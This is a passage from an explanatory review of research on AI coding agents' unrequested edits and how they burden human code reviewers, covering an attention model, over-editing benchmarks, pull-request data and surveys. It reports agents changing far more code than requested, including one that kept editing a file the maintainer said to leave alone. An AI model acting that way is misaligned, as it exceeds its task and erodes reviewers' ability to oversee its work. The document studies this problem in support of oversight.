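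This may not matter much for ordinary work. Longer changes are usually more complex too, so a team that keeps its changes small will tend to get simpler ones. It matters more for unrequested edits, which can add many lines without adding much logic. For example, renaming a variable throughout a file makes the diff longer but leaves the number of branches unchanged. None of these experiments tested whether the extra length alone makes reviewers miss more defects.

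To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to keep the task and the defect the same and vary only the amount of other code in the diff. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes an experiment that comes closer to this by splitting a change into parts. A more direct test would be to plant the same mistake in the online shop's two-line and twelve-line fixes and give each reviewer one of them at random.

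## Why would unrequested edits make the requested ones harder to check?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which reviewers check the same fix with and without unrequested edits. The claim that harmless extra lines hide mistakes elsewhere therefore depends on an argument about attention. A reviewer has limited attention and doesn't know beforehand which line is wrong, so checking the unrequested lines leaves less attention for the requested ones.

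### A simple model of attention

Suppose a reviewer has enough attention for B looks, each at a single line, and the looks land at random among the N lines of a change. One line has a defect, and the reviewer finds it if any look lands there. Each look misses it with probability 1 − 1/N, so all B looks miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^B. Unless the change is very short, this is close to exp(−B/N), which is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −B/N. The chance of finding the defect is therefore about

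1 − exp(−B/N)

The formula comes from search theory. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search*, the field dates from the 1940s, when Koopman calculated for the US Navy how likely an observer in a patrol aircraft was to spot a ship's wake. Nobody has established that code reviewers follow this formula, so it is only an illustration, and the value of B below is arbitrary.

Suppose a requested fix is 50 lines long and contains one defect, and the reviewer has time for 100 looks at individual lines. Each line gets two looks on average, and the chance of finding the defect is 86%. If the agent adds 150 unrequested lines, all correct, each line gets half a look on average and the chance falls to 39%, even though the fix and its defect are unchanged.

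The chance of finding the defect depends on whether the reviewer's attention grows with the diff. The table gives that chance under three assumptions about attention. In the fourth column, the reviewer is assumed to give twice the attention to a diff four times as long.

| Unrequested lines | Total lines | Attention stays at 100 | Attention grows with the square root of length | Attention grows in step with length |
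|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 50 | 100 | 63% | 76% | 86% |
| 150 | 200 | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| 450 | 500 | 18% | 47% | 86% |

If attention grows in step with length, unrequested edits cost the reviewer time but hide nothing.

The model also implies that extra lines do little harm when a reviewer takes many looks. With 100 looks, the chance of finding a defect stays above 99.9% in both the two-line and twelve-line versions of the online shop's diff. If the reviewer gives a trivial-looking bug fix only five looks, the chance is about 97% for two lines and 35% for twelve. But even someone who looked at every line might miss the gift-card problem, because seeing it requires knowing that an order can total zero. The model leaves this out because it assumes that one look at a faulty line is enough to find the defect.

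Random looks are also wasteful, since some lines get several and others none. A reviewer who used the same 100 looks to read steadily from top to bottom would cover every line of a 100-line diff and half of a 200-line one. For that reader, extra lines don't lower the chance of finding the defect until the diff exceeds 100 lines, and the chance then falls to 50% at 200 lines. So the formula probably exaggerates the loss for careful readers.

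### Does attention grow with the change?

Real reviewers seem to fall between the extremes in the table. In the jEdit experiment, reviewers spent about three times as long on changes that had many times more lines. Rahman and colleagues found that each file gets fewer comments as pull requests grow.

The jEdit results provide a rough test of the model. If attention is proportional to the minutes spent, and the amount per minute is set so that the formula matches the 59% Baum and colleagues observed for the small change, the formula gives 31% for change B and 15% for change A. Reviewers found 35% of the defects in each. The estimate is close for B but much too low for A, which contained a lot of moved code. Two changes with different defects can't confirm or refute a model, but the error for A suggests that some lines need much less attention than others.

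The model also wrongly assumes that reviewers spread their attention evenly. Besides their experiment, Fregnan and colleagues analysed pull requests from 138 popular Java projects and found that files shown later received fewer comments, even after controlling for the number of lines added and the number of commenters. Test files also received fewer comments than other files. If comments reflect attention, 150 unrequested lines in a test file at the end of the list may take little attention away from the requested edit, while the same lines near the top could take a lot.

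### Which extra lines can a reviewer skim?

People give less attention to code that repeats. *How programmers read regular code* (Jbara and Feitelson) tracked the eye movements of 18 students and two lecturers as they worked out what a short program did. Some of the programs repeated a pattern several times with small variations. Readers concentrated on the first few repetitions and sometimes only skimmed the rest, and their effort fell roughly exponentially from one repetition to the next. They were trying to understand the code, not find mistakes, but a reviewer checking the same rename in forty places may well behave similarly.

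In the model, unrequested edits interfere much less with the review if the reviewer can skim them. If each of the 150 unrequested lines is part of a simple rename and needs only a tenth of the usual attention, they count as 15 lines. The chance of finding the defect in the requested fix is then 79%, compared with 39% if all the lines need full attention.

The reviewer has to recognise an edit as mechanical before skimming it, though. Diffs don't label refactorings, which are changes to the structure of code that don't affect its behaviour (Brito and Valente, 2021, *RAID*). The removed and added copies of a moved function may even be in different files, and the reviewer has to match them up. People make mistakes when refactoring by hand, and *RefDistiller*, a tool described in *Understanding Code Change with Micro-Changes* (2024), checks manual refactorings for missing or extra edits.

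Many of the unrequested edits that agents make change what the program does, so they are not mechanical. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied changes with which agents had solved tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python programming problems. They split each change into blocks of neighbouring lines, undid one block at a time, and counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. They then ran 3,559 unneeded blocks on further inputs, and 89% changed the program's behaviour, for example by making it stop with an error on certain inputs. The shop's check for orders of zero or less is an edit of this kind. The other 11% were checks that had no effect or duplicated existing ones.

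A reviewer who skimmed those blocks would therefore miss real changes in behaviour. However, the 89% probably doesn't apply to unrequested edits in general. Undoing a rename in only one of the places it affects usually breaks the program, so this method would count that block as needed. Some of the unneeded blocks may also serve the request in ways the tests don't cover.

### Sorting the edits

To judge whether an edit is right, a reviewer has to know its purpose, which for a requested edit can be found in the request. Suppose a shop's owner asks for free shipping to include orders of exactly 50 euros, and an AI changes ">" to ">=" but also adds a check for orders of zero or less. The reviewer can compare the first edit with what the owner asked for. For the second, the reviewer has to work out whether it is part of the fix and, if it isn't, decide what the program should do with such orders.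 This can take longer than checking the fix.

Sorting requested edits from unrequested ones uses attention that could have gone into finding defects. If sorting takes a tenth of a look per line, a 200-line diff requires 20 of the reviewer's 100 looks for sorting, and the chance of finding the defect drops from 39% to 33%. For the 50-line fix alone, sorting lowers the chance only from 86% to 85%.

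*The effects of change decomposition on code review* cites earlier work by Kirinuki and colleagues (2014) in which reviewers of tangled changes had to search for the edits that served the stated task. Its own experiment tests whether tangling harms review. Twenty-eight developers and students reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a simple arcade game, with three planted defects. The changes gave one enemy new behaviour and moved some logic shared by all the enemies into one place. Half of the participants received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received them in separate pull requests.

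Participants with the tangled pull request raised six false alarms (complaints about correct code), and the other participants raised one. In one false alarm, a reviewer objected that only one part of the program used a certain function, when other parts used it too. This is direct evidence that mixing purposes confuses reviewers, though seven false alarms is a small sample.

Participants who reviewed the tangled version found 20 of a possible 42 defects, compared with 17 of 42 for the group with separate pull requests, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups took about the same time, roughly 14 and 13 minutes. With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The result is also what the attention model predicts, because both groups read the same number of lines in about the same time. The experiment doesn't show what happens when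 someone adds lines.

### Pairs of edits

Two edits can each look right and still be wrong together, as with the swapped arguments in the jEdit experiment. To rule this out, a reviewer has to consider the edits in pairs, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of edits. A change with n edits has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so three edits have 3 pairs and twelve have 66.

Suppose the request needed three of those twelve parts and the agent added the other nine. Then 3 of the pairs contain two requested parts, 27 contain one requested and one unrequested part, and 36 contain two unrequested parts. To be sure the requested parts work as intended, the reviewer has to consider 30 pairs instead of 3, even if they ignore how the unrequested parts affect each other.

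This arithmetic overstates the work because most pairs don't interact. A reviewer can quickly see that a reworded error message in one file doesn't affect a renamed variable in another. Programmers divide code into functions and files partly to keep interactions few. If each part interacted with only two others, twelve parts would have 12 interacting pairs and three parts would have 3, so the number would grow in proportion to the size of the change. But the reviewer would still have to find out which 12 of the 66 pairs interact, which is harder in unfamiliar code. It is unclear how many pairs reviewers actually compare.

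The same growth affects automated checks. Goel and colleagues undid blocks one at a time, which takes 12 test runs for a change with 12 blocks. Testing every pair as well would take another 66 runs. Their method can therefore miss a pair of unneeded blocks if removing only one of them breaks the program.

The attention model gives another reason to expect reviewers to miss defects that span two places. If the reviewer has to look at both places, and the chance of looking at one doesn't depend on the other, the chance of finding the defect is the square of the earlier figure. That chance is 75% for the 50-line fix and falls to 15% once the agent adds 150 lines. The larger drop for delocalized defects in the jEdit experiment fits this, though more complicated logic could also explain part of the drop.

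### Adding code around a fixed change

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Meta. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomised trials from late 2024. When a reviewer commented on a change, an AI system suggested a correction to the change's author. In the first trial, one group of reviewers also saw these suggestions below their comments, while a control group had no suggestions. The reviewers who saw them spent over 5% longer on each change. Engineers said they felt obliged to check the AI's code before approving the change.

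In the second trial, the tool hid the suggestions from reviewers unless they chose to open them. Viewing time was only about 1% higher than in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Authors still saw the suggestions and accepted them about as often as before.

These trials are good evidence that people read extra code when a tool shows it to them, even if they didn't set out to review it. But the suggestions were responses to the reviewer's own comments and appeared separately from the author's edits, so nobody had to work out why they were there. An agent's unrequested edits are mixed in with the requested ones, so they would probably be harder to set aside.

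More importantly, Maddila and colleagues measured review time, not missed defects. The extra minutes may have been enough to cover the extra reading, so that reviewers checked the author's code as well as before. Or they may have been too few, so that reviewers gave the author's code less attention. The argument against harmless extra lines depends on the second possibility. The jEdit results make it plausible, but it remains an inference.

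## How much code do AI agents change beyond what was asked?

If unrequested edits use up a reviewer's attention, the harm depends on how often agents make them. These edits are hard to count in ordinary work because a task rarely has a known smallest solution to compare with the agent's diff. Some researchers get around this by breaking working code and asking AI models to repair it.

### Small repairs with a known answer

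Zhu and colleagues planted one or two small faults in each of 400 working Python functions from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems with tests. For example, they changed "<" to "<=", swapped a plus for a minus or shifted a position in a list by one. They kept a faulty function only if it failed its tests. Undoing the planted faults always repairs the function and changes at most two lines. In half of the cases, the repair changes a single token, which is one word, number, operator or punctuation mark.

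The researchers then asked models to fix the functions and measured how much code each successful repair changed. They counted the fewest tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the faulty version into the repaired one, ignoring comments and formatting. Dividing this count by the number of tokens in the longer version gives a distance, d, between 0 and 1. The excess edit distance is

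excess = d(faulty version, model's repair) − d(faulty version, known repair)

An excess of zero means that the model changed no more than it had to.

In the online shop example, the body of the shipping function has nine tokens: "if", "total", ">", "50", ":", "return", "0", "return" and "5". The two-line fix replaces one of them, so its distance is 1/9, or 0.11. The tidied version has 19 tokens and requires ten insertions and two replacements, so its distance is 12/19, or 0.63. The excess is 0.63 − 0.11 = 0.52. The excess doesn't count the function that the agent moved, because the measure covers only the body of the function being repaired.

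The same edits produce a smaller excess in a longer function. In a function of 110 tokens, the average length in the study, the same twelve token edits would give an excess of about 0.09.

### How much the models added

For the one-line bug described earlier, GPT-5.4 added 60 lines that checked the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Zhu and colleagues gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among models whose five repairs all passed the tests, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60. The bug was the same every time, so the difference comes from the models.

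The mean excess across all 400 tasks was 0.195. This average covers 50 model settings, because many models were run both with and without extended reasoning. In a 110-token function, that excess is equivalent to inserting about 30 tokens to fix a fault that needed one or two.

The researchers then repeated the test with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added to the request. The mean excess fell to 0.131, or about 19 inserted tokens, and it fell in all 50 settings. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose slightly. The table gives the excess for eight of the models, all with reasoning.

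| Model | Plain request | Request to keep the original code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

With the instruction, GPT-5.5 changed much less code, but still more than Claude Opus 4.7 did without it. GPT-5.5 changed less than GPT-5, while Claude Opus 4.7 changed slightly more than Opus 4.6.

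The repairs also varied widely in size. In a larger set of 8,195 successful repairs by five models, about a third were no bigger than the known repair, and 6% had an excess of 0.5 or more. GPT-5.5 sorted this 6% by the kind of extra code they contained, and a repair could belong to several categories. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% replaced the function's method of computing its result, and 35% changed its output or side effects. Other models mostly assigned the same labels, though less often for the last category.

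A reviewer can't safely skim edits like these, and Goel and colleagues found similar ones in agents' solutions to larger problems.

### Do people find the smaller repair easier to review?

Zhu and colleagues asked three developers, each with five to ten years of experience, to compare 100 pairs of repairs. Both repairs in a pair fixed the same faulty function and passed its tests, and the developers didn't know which models had written them. For each pair, they chose which repair was easier to review and understand, and which was more faithful to the original code.

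When a majority found one repair easier to review, that repair had the smaller excess distance in 94.8% of cases. For faithfulness, the figure was 96.9%. A measure of the branches and nesting each repair added matched the majority's view of reviewability in only 72.7% of cases. The developers were volunteers who knew the authors personally, but they didn't see the models' names or the scores, which limits how much that relationship could have affected their answers.

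This is good evidence that developers prefer to review smaller repairs, but much weaker evidence that they would catch more defects in them, because nobody asked them to look for defects. People may also be poor judges of what affects their reviewing, as the file-order experiment suggested.

A large excess doesn't always mean that a model made needless edits, since a bug can have more than one reasonable fix. One person checked 100 successful repairs with a large excess and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternatives and 4 were unclear. A team that automatically rejected such repairs would therefore reject some good ones, about one in six in this sample.

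### Longer code and agents with tools

The functions in this study averaged about ten lines. A model that rewrites a ten-line function from scratch might not rewrite a thousand-line file, so the excess distances may not apply to larger programs. The researchers also called the models directly, whereas a coding agent can search the codebase and run tests before it submits anything. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody seems to have published a similar test of the newer GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5.

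Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, also planted bugs in working programs, but they measured "precision", the share of a model's edits that the repair needed. If a repair needs two changed lines and the model changes those and three others, its precision is 40%. They told all nine models in their main test to edit as little as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex were about equal on test results, each passing on about 76% of tasks, but Claude's precision was 72% and GPT's was 40%.

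Even when it could run tests, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a precision of only about 50%. Chai and colleagues also tried models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on longer bugs, some of them in files from real projects. Again, the models that passed the most tests were not always the most precise.

These percentages probably overstate how common over-editing is. The researchers removed tasks that at least seven of the nine models had solved perfectly, which excluded tasks where most models had edited precisely. Edits that fail to fix a bug also lower the precision score, so it partly measures whether the model fixed the bug.

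For tasks in whole codebases, researchers usually don't know the smallest solution, so they compare the agent's diff with a reference solution, often the change that the project's developers made. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) examined 1,083 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved across five benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, its typical diff was about as long as the reference. It was longer on FeatBench and shorter on FeatureBench.

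The reference solutions may explain part of this. Comments and documentation make up a third of the reference lines in FeatureBench, and an agent can often leave them out and still pass the tests. FeatBench gives the agent no hints about how to build the requested feature, which leaves more room for a longer solution. A diff longer than the reference is therefore a reason to look for unneeded edits, but it doesn't prove there are any.

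A diff about as long as the reference solution can still contain unneeded blocks. Goel and colleagues found thousands of them in agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks on which Opus 4.6's solutions were about as long as the reference.

### Are agents' pull requests larger than people's?

In real projects, agents' pull requests are not consistently larger than people's. Three studies from 2026 compared the two using AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

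Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared 31,268 pull requests by agents with 6,135 by people. The median was 90 changed lines for agents and 88 for people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agents' pull requests had medians of three changed files and one commit (a saved set of edits), compared with four files and two commits for people's. About two thirds of the agent pull requests in the dataset came from Codex, so the agent medians mostly describe one product.

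Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, looked only at merged pull requests and found that people's were larger than agents'. A randomly chosen pull request by a person would have more changed lines than a randomly chosen one by an agent about 66% of the time, and more changed files about 72% of the time. The counting method may explain some of the difference in lines. They added up the lines changed in every commit, so a line changed in two commits counted twice, which inflates the size of pull requests with many commits.

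Their commit figures are harder to interpret. They write that people made more commits per pull request, but their totals give averages of about 18 for agents and 5 for people. A few agent pull requests with very many commits could explain the mismatch, or the total for agents may include something other than separate commits. Pham and Ghaleb's medians are a safer guide to the typical pull request.

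Both studies pool many projects. As Farrag (2026) points out in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, developers use agents more in projects of some sizes than others, so a pooled comparison may partly reflect differences between projects. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) reduced this problem by comparing 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, all taken from the same projects and periods. It found no clear overall difference in changed lines, but the agents differed from one another.

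The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen pull request from an agent is larger than a randomly chosen one from a person, counting ties as half. A value of 50% means neither tends to be larger.

| Agent | More lines | More files | More commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 64% | 63% | No clear difference |
| Devin | 63% | No clear difference | 67% |
| Cursor | No clear difference | 44% | No clear difference |
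| Codex | 45% | No clear difference | 37% |
| GitHub Copilot | 41% | 41% | 59% |

Claude Code's pull requests tended to change more lines and files than people's, while Copilot's tended to change fewer of both. This doesn't mean Claude Code over-edits more, since developers may give it bigger tasks, and Claude models were among those that over-edited least in Zhu and colleagues' test.

The data also don't cleanly separate agent-written code from human-written code. Farrag notes that many agent pull requests come from a project developer's account, and that developer may have changed the agent's code before submitting it. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted a pull request as human if it had no visible sign of an agent, so some of those pull requests may contain AI-written code. Their data end in November 2025, and Pham and Ghaleb's end in July 2025, so neither study covers the current agents.

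### Why total size doesn't reveal unrequested edits

The length of a diff includes both the lines the task needed and the lines it didn't. Suppose a person fixes a bug with 90 lines, all necessary, and an agent updates documentation with 50 necessary lines and 40 unrequested ones. Both pull requests have 90 lines, but only the agent's gives the reviewer unnecessary work.

Agents and people work on different tasks. In Pham and Ghaleb's data, documentation and tests were the third and fourth most common kinds of task in agents' pull requests, and together made up 19% of them. In people's pull requests, the third and fourth most common were routine upkeep and changes to how the program is built. People also make unrequested edits, so an agent whose diffs are as long as people's may still be over-editing.

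Extra edits can also be harder to notice when an agent misses required ones. Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, gave a Codex-based agent 40 maintenance tasks in a company's codebase. They afterwards checked its work on each task against a list of the places, such as source files, that a correct change should edit. The agent made 56 edits outside the list and missed 62 that were on it.

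The published scores imply that the lists contained 108 places and that the agent edited 102. By that count, its changes were about the right size, but fewer than half were in the expected places. When the researchers also told the agent which files it could edit and which to leave alone, extra edits fell to 22 and missed edits to 34.

This was a small pilot in one codebase, with one run per task in each condition. Some of the 56 extra edits may have been reasonable solutions that the researchers hadn't expected. But the method suits the question, because it compares the agent's edits with a record of what the task called for.

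Such records are rare in open-source projects, where a reviewer's complaint may be the only sign that an edit was unwanted. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe a pull request in which Devin changed a file that the maintainer wanted left alone. "Don't edit this file at all," the maintainer wrote, and had to ask again when the next version still contained some of the changes. A count of changed lines would not distinguish those edits from the ones the maintainer wanted.

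## How do people review AI-written changes in practice?

Small diffs make oversight easier only if someone reads them, and in GitHub data up to mid-2025, most pull requests by agents show no sign of human review. But in projects that receive pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers take part in both at similarly low rates.

### How often does a person take part?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, by Duma and colleagues, covers 33,596 pull requests by AI agents, all from projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review. Of the 38.6% with a recorded review, 58.8% were reviewed only by AI agents, 10.1% only by people, and 31.1% by both. Overall, people visibly took part in reviewing 15.9% of the pull requests.

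The researchers then compared agents' pull requests with people's in projects that had both. The table shows each outcome as a share of all pull requests in its column.

| | By agents, all projects | By agents, projects with both kinds | By people, projects with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI reviewers | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
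| Only human reviewers | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Any human reviewer | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The last two columns are the fairer comparison, and in them people took part in review about equally often whether an agent or a person wrote the code. The share of agents' pull requests with a human reviewer nearly doubles from the first column to the second, so the result depends heavily on which projects the researchers include.

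Records like these can miss a real review. Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, although a maintainer may have read the diff and merged it without commenting. The developer who ran the agent may also have checked the code before submitting it. Conversely, a person who writes only "lgtm" ("looks good to me") counts as a human reviewer.

Practice may also have changed since 2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined merged pull requests in the full histories of a different set of public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests by agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the share for people's pull requests, which stayed at about 14%.

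Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's if the developer who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer, but less if that developer counts as an author checking their own work. That developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of people's pull requests had no independent reviewer.

The developer who set an agent's task is a useful check on its work because they know what they asked for and are well placed to notice an edit they didn't request. But their review doesn't give the team a second person who understands the code, and they may be less critical of work they started themselves.

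### What do people do when they take part?

People participate equally in reviewing pull requests by agents and by people, but they write different kinds of comments. In projects with both kinds of pull request, 25.9% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. Excluding these instructions and commands to other automatic tools, people left about 43 comments per 100 pull requests by agents and 74 per 100 by people.

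A person can read code carefully before giving an instruction, so this doesn't prove that people evaluate agents' code less. The comparison also doesn't control for the size or difficulty of the changes. But the finding is a reason not to assume that a person who took part in a review judged the code.

Once people start discussing an agent's code, the discussion tends to be slightly longer. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 review conversations, each about a particular block of changed lines, from 300 open-source projects. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on code written by agents than on code written by people.

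This finding is less firm than the size of the dataset suggests. People started 123,393 of the conversations, and only 6,519 of those concerned agents' code. The researchers identified the author by the account that opened the pull request, so an agent's work counts as human if a developer submitted it under their own name. An extra round could mean that the reviewer was more careful or that the agent misunderstood the first request.

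Most conversations in this dataset began with a comment from an AI reviewer, and 85% to 87% of those comments received no reply. Someone may still have acted on them, but the dataset contains no evidence that a person considered them.

Individual reviewers also seem to approve more and comment less as they review more of agents' work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The typical pull request stayed about the same size throughout, so smaller diffs don't explain the change.

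Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers got used to agents' code and stopped inspecting it as closely. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust agents would approve more often but inspect just as thoroughly, whereas these reviewers also commented less.

That argument is weak, because an approval needs fewer comments than a request for changes. If agents' code improved during 2025, reviewers would have approved more and commented less even if they read every line as carefully as before. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of code quality. They found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which counts somewhat against an improvement in the code. But each reviewer's experience grows as the months pass, so the two are hard to separate.

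Agarwal and colleagues describe their finding as the opposite of this one because it suggests that oversight is getting stronger. Both findings can be true, since people may now review more of the agents' pull requests but look at each one less closely. The median wait for a reviewer's response in Yu and colleagues' data also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which could be a sign of a growing backlog.

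### What do reviewers say they require?

When asked directly, most reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. *Plausible Is Not Enough*, by the same four researchers, reports the same figures for respondents' countries and experience. The two papers almost certainly describe one survey, so their results don't corroborate each other.

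In the survey, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. To approve an AI-written change, 61.1% said they require more evidence than for a person's, 27.6% about the same and 11.3% less. If they couldn't verify part of a change in the time available, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a person's.

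Respondents also wanted different evidence for AI-written changes than for changes written by a person. For a person's change, the most common answer was tests that cover the risky behaviour (41.0%). For an AI-written change, only 23.8% chose tests, and 55.2% said they need to reason through all the critical cases themselves. That reasoning takes longer in a larger diff. Consistent with this, more respondents said size affects how far they initially trust an AI-written change (57.7%) than said so for a person's change (45.0%).

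The survey then asked how likely respondents would be to accept each of eight kinds of change without further explanation, if the change had passed its automatic tests. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
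| Refactor that claims no change in behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that handles several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Refactors had by far the largest drop. Much unrequested cleanup is refactoring, like the rename and the move in the online shop's second diff. About four in five respondents would hesitate to accept such a refactor from an AI without an explanation. A fix that takes seconds to check may then have to wait until someone justifies the edits that the owner didn't request.

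Some tidying would count as low-risk cleanup, which 73.6% of respondents would accept from an AI. But a reviewer has to read an edit to find out whether it is low-risk, and even truly mechanical edits can take a lot of effort to review. One respondent had stopped reviewing broad AI-written refactors in one pass because the work grows quickly when edits spread across many files.

The gaps in the table probably overstate the effect of AI authorship. The question about AI always followed the one about people, which can prompt respondents to contrast the two, and it was specifically about additional explanation from a human. Rahman, Alam and colleagues therefore call the gaps upper bounds. The answers also reflect what people think they would do, and someone who says they would demand an explanation may still approve the change without one when busy.

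### Does knowing that AI wrote the code change the decision?

An experiment produced different results from the survey. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers whether to accept a code revision, which is a proposed edit to a short piece of code that a developer can accept with a single action. They varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed it to a person or an AI. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough*, developers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect.

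The lack of a clear effect doesn't prove that labels never matter. *Plausible Is Not Enough* also describes two smaller experiments with students. In one, 28 participants did more of some kinds of checking when told that an AI had written the code. In the other, 37 participants were slightly less likely to accept changes labelled as machine-written, though that study concerned an older kind of automatic repair tool.

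A label on a short piece of code also leaves out much of what reviewers consider at work, such as whether they know the author and whether anyone can explain the change. So reviewers may really be stricter with agents' pull requests. Still, the experiment is better evidence than the survey about the mistakes people let through, because it recorded actual decisions, some of them wrong.

The complexity result matters more for unrequested edits. Revisions are short, so a small diff doesn't protect a reviewer from accepting bad code if the code is complicated. The jEdit experiment couldn't separate complexity from length, but this result suggests that complexity does harm by itself. Adding input checks and fallbacks, as an agent might, makes the code more complex as well as longer, whereas a rename mostly lengthens the diff. If a team can discourage only one of these habits, the extra checks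 are probably the better target.

### Which changes get merged?

People merge agents' larger pull requests less often than their smaller ones. Farrag cites two 2026 studies that found this, one by Ehsani and colleagues and one by Destefanis and colleagues. The second found it for every agent examined. This might be a safeguard, if reviewers turn down changes that are too big to check.

The reasons for rejection give that idea little support. Ehsani and colleagues read rejected pull requests by hand and found that most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the program no longer built or passed its tests. None of these requires a reviewer to find a defect by reading the diff. Hindi and colleagues, in another study that Farrag cites, found that most rejected pull requests had no comments on particular lines. Larger changes also tend to attempt harder tasks,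 so they would probably fail more often however well people reviewed them.

Security allows a more direct test, because a program can search both merged and rejected changes for some kinds of flaw. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep, a tool that looks for risky patterns in code, on projects before and after each of 675 security-related pull requests by AI agents. Of these changes, 104 (15.4%) introduced at least one new warning. The most common warning was for text-matching patterns that an attacker could use to slow the program down. Others were for code that might let an attacker run commands or reach private files.

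The published percentages imply that developers merged 51 of the 104 pull requests with a new warning, rejected 29 and left 24 open. In total, they merged 354 security-related pull requests and rejected 219, so 14.4% of the merged changes and 13.2% of the rejected ones had a new warning. If reviewers had been filtering out these flaws, the share should have been noticeably higher among the rejected changes.

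Semgrep warnings flag possible vulnerabilities, and reviewers may have correctly judged some of these harmless. It is also unclear how many of the merged changes a person reviewed. The figures are therefore better evidence about the whole process of accepting agents' code than about how well people review it.

In a model that controlled for 18 other factors, the number of added lines had no clear relationship with whether a change in this sample was merged. The project's usual merge rate and the submitter's past success were much better predictors. Rabbi and colleagues note that security changes are usually small, which may be why size mattered less here than in the studies Farrag cites.

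### Is the tighter limit size, volume or missing review?

The chance that a person catches a defect is the share of pull requests that people review multiplied by review effectiveness. The table combines two estimates of that share with the jEdit experiment's results for large and small changes.

| Share of pull requests a person reviews | Chance of catching a defect in a large change (35% effectiveness) | Chance of catching a defect in a small change (59% effectiveness) |
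|---|---|---|
| 16% | 6% | 9% |
| 86% | 30% | 51% |

The 16% is the share with visible human participation across all of Duma and colleagues' projects. The 86% is roughly the share of agents' merged pull requests that had a human review in early 2026, according to Agarwal and colleagues. These estimates are all rough, so the resulting percentages are only illustrative.

When people review only 16% of changes, missing review clearly limits defect detection more than diff size does. Reviewing every change would make catching a defect about six times as likely, while making large changes small would raise the chance by about two thirds. When people already review 86% of changes, reviewing the rest would raise the chance by only about a sixth, so size matters more. Even so, this comparison overstates the benefit of smaller changes, because the large jEdit changes were many times longer than the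 small one and more complicated. Removing unrequested edits would usually shrink a diff by much less.

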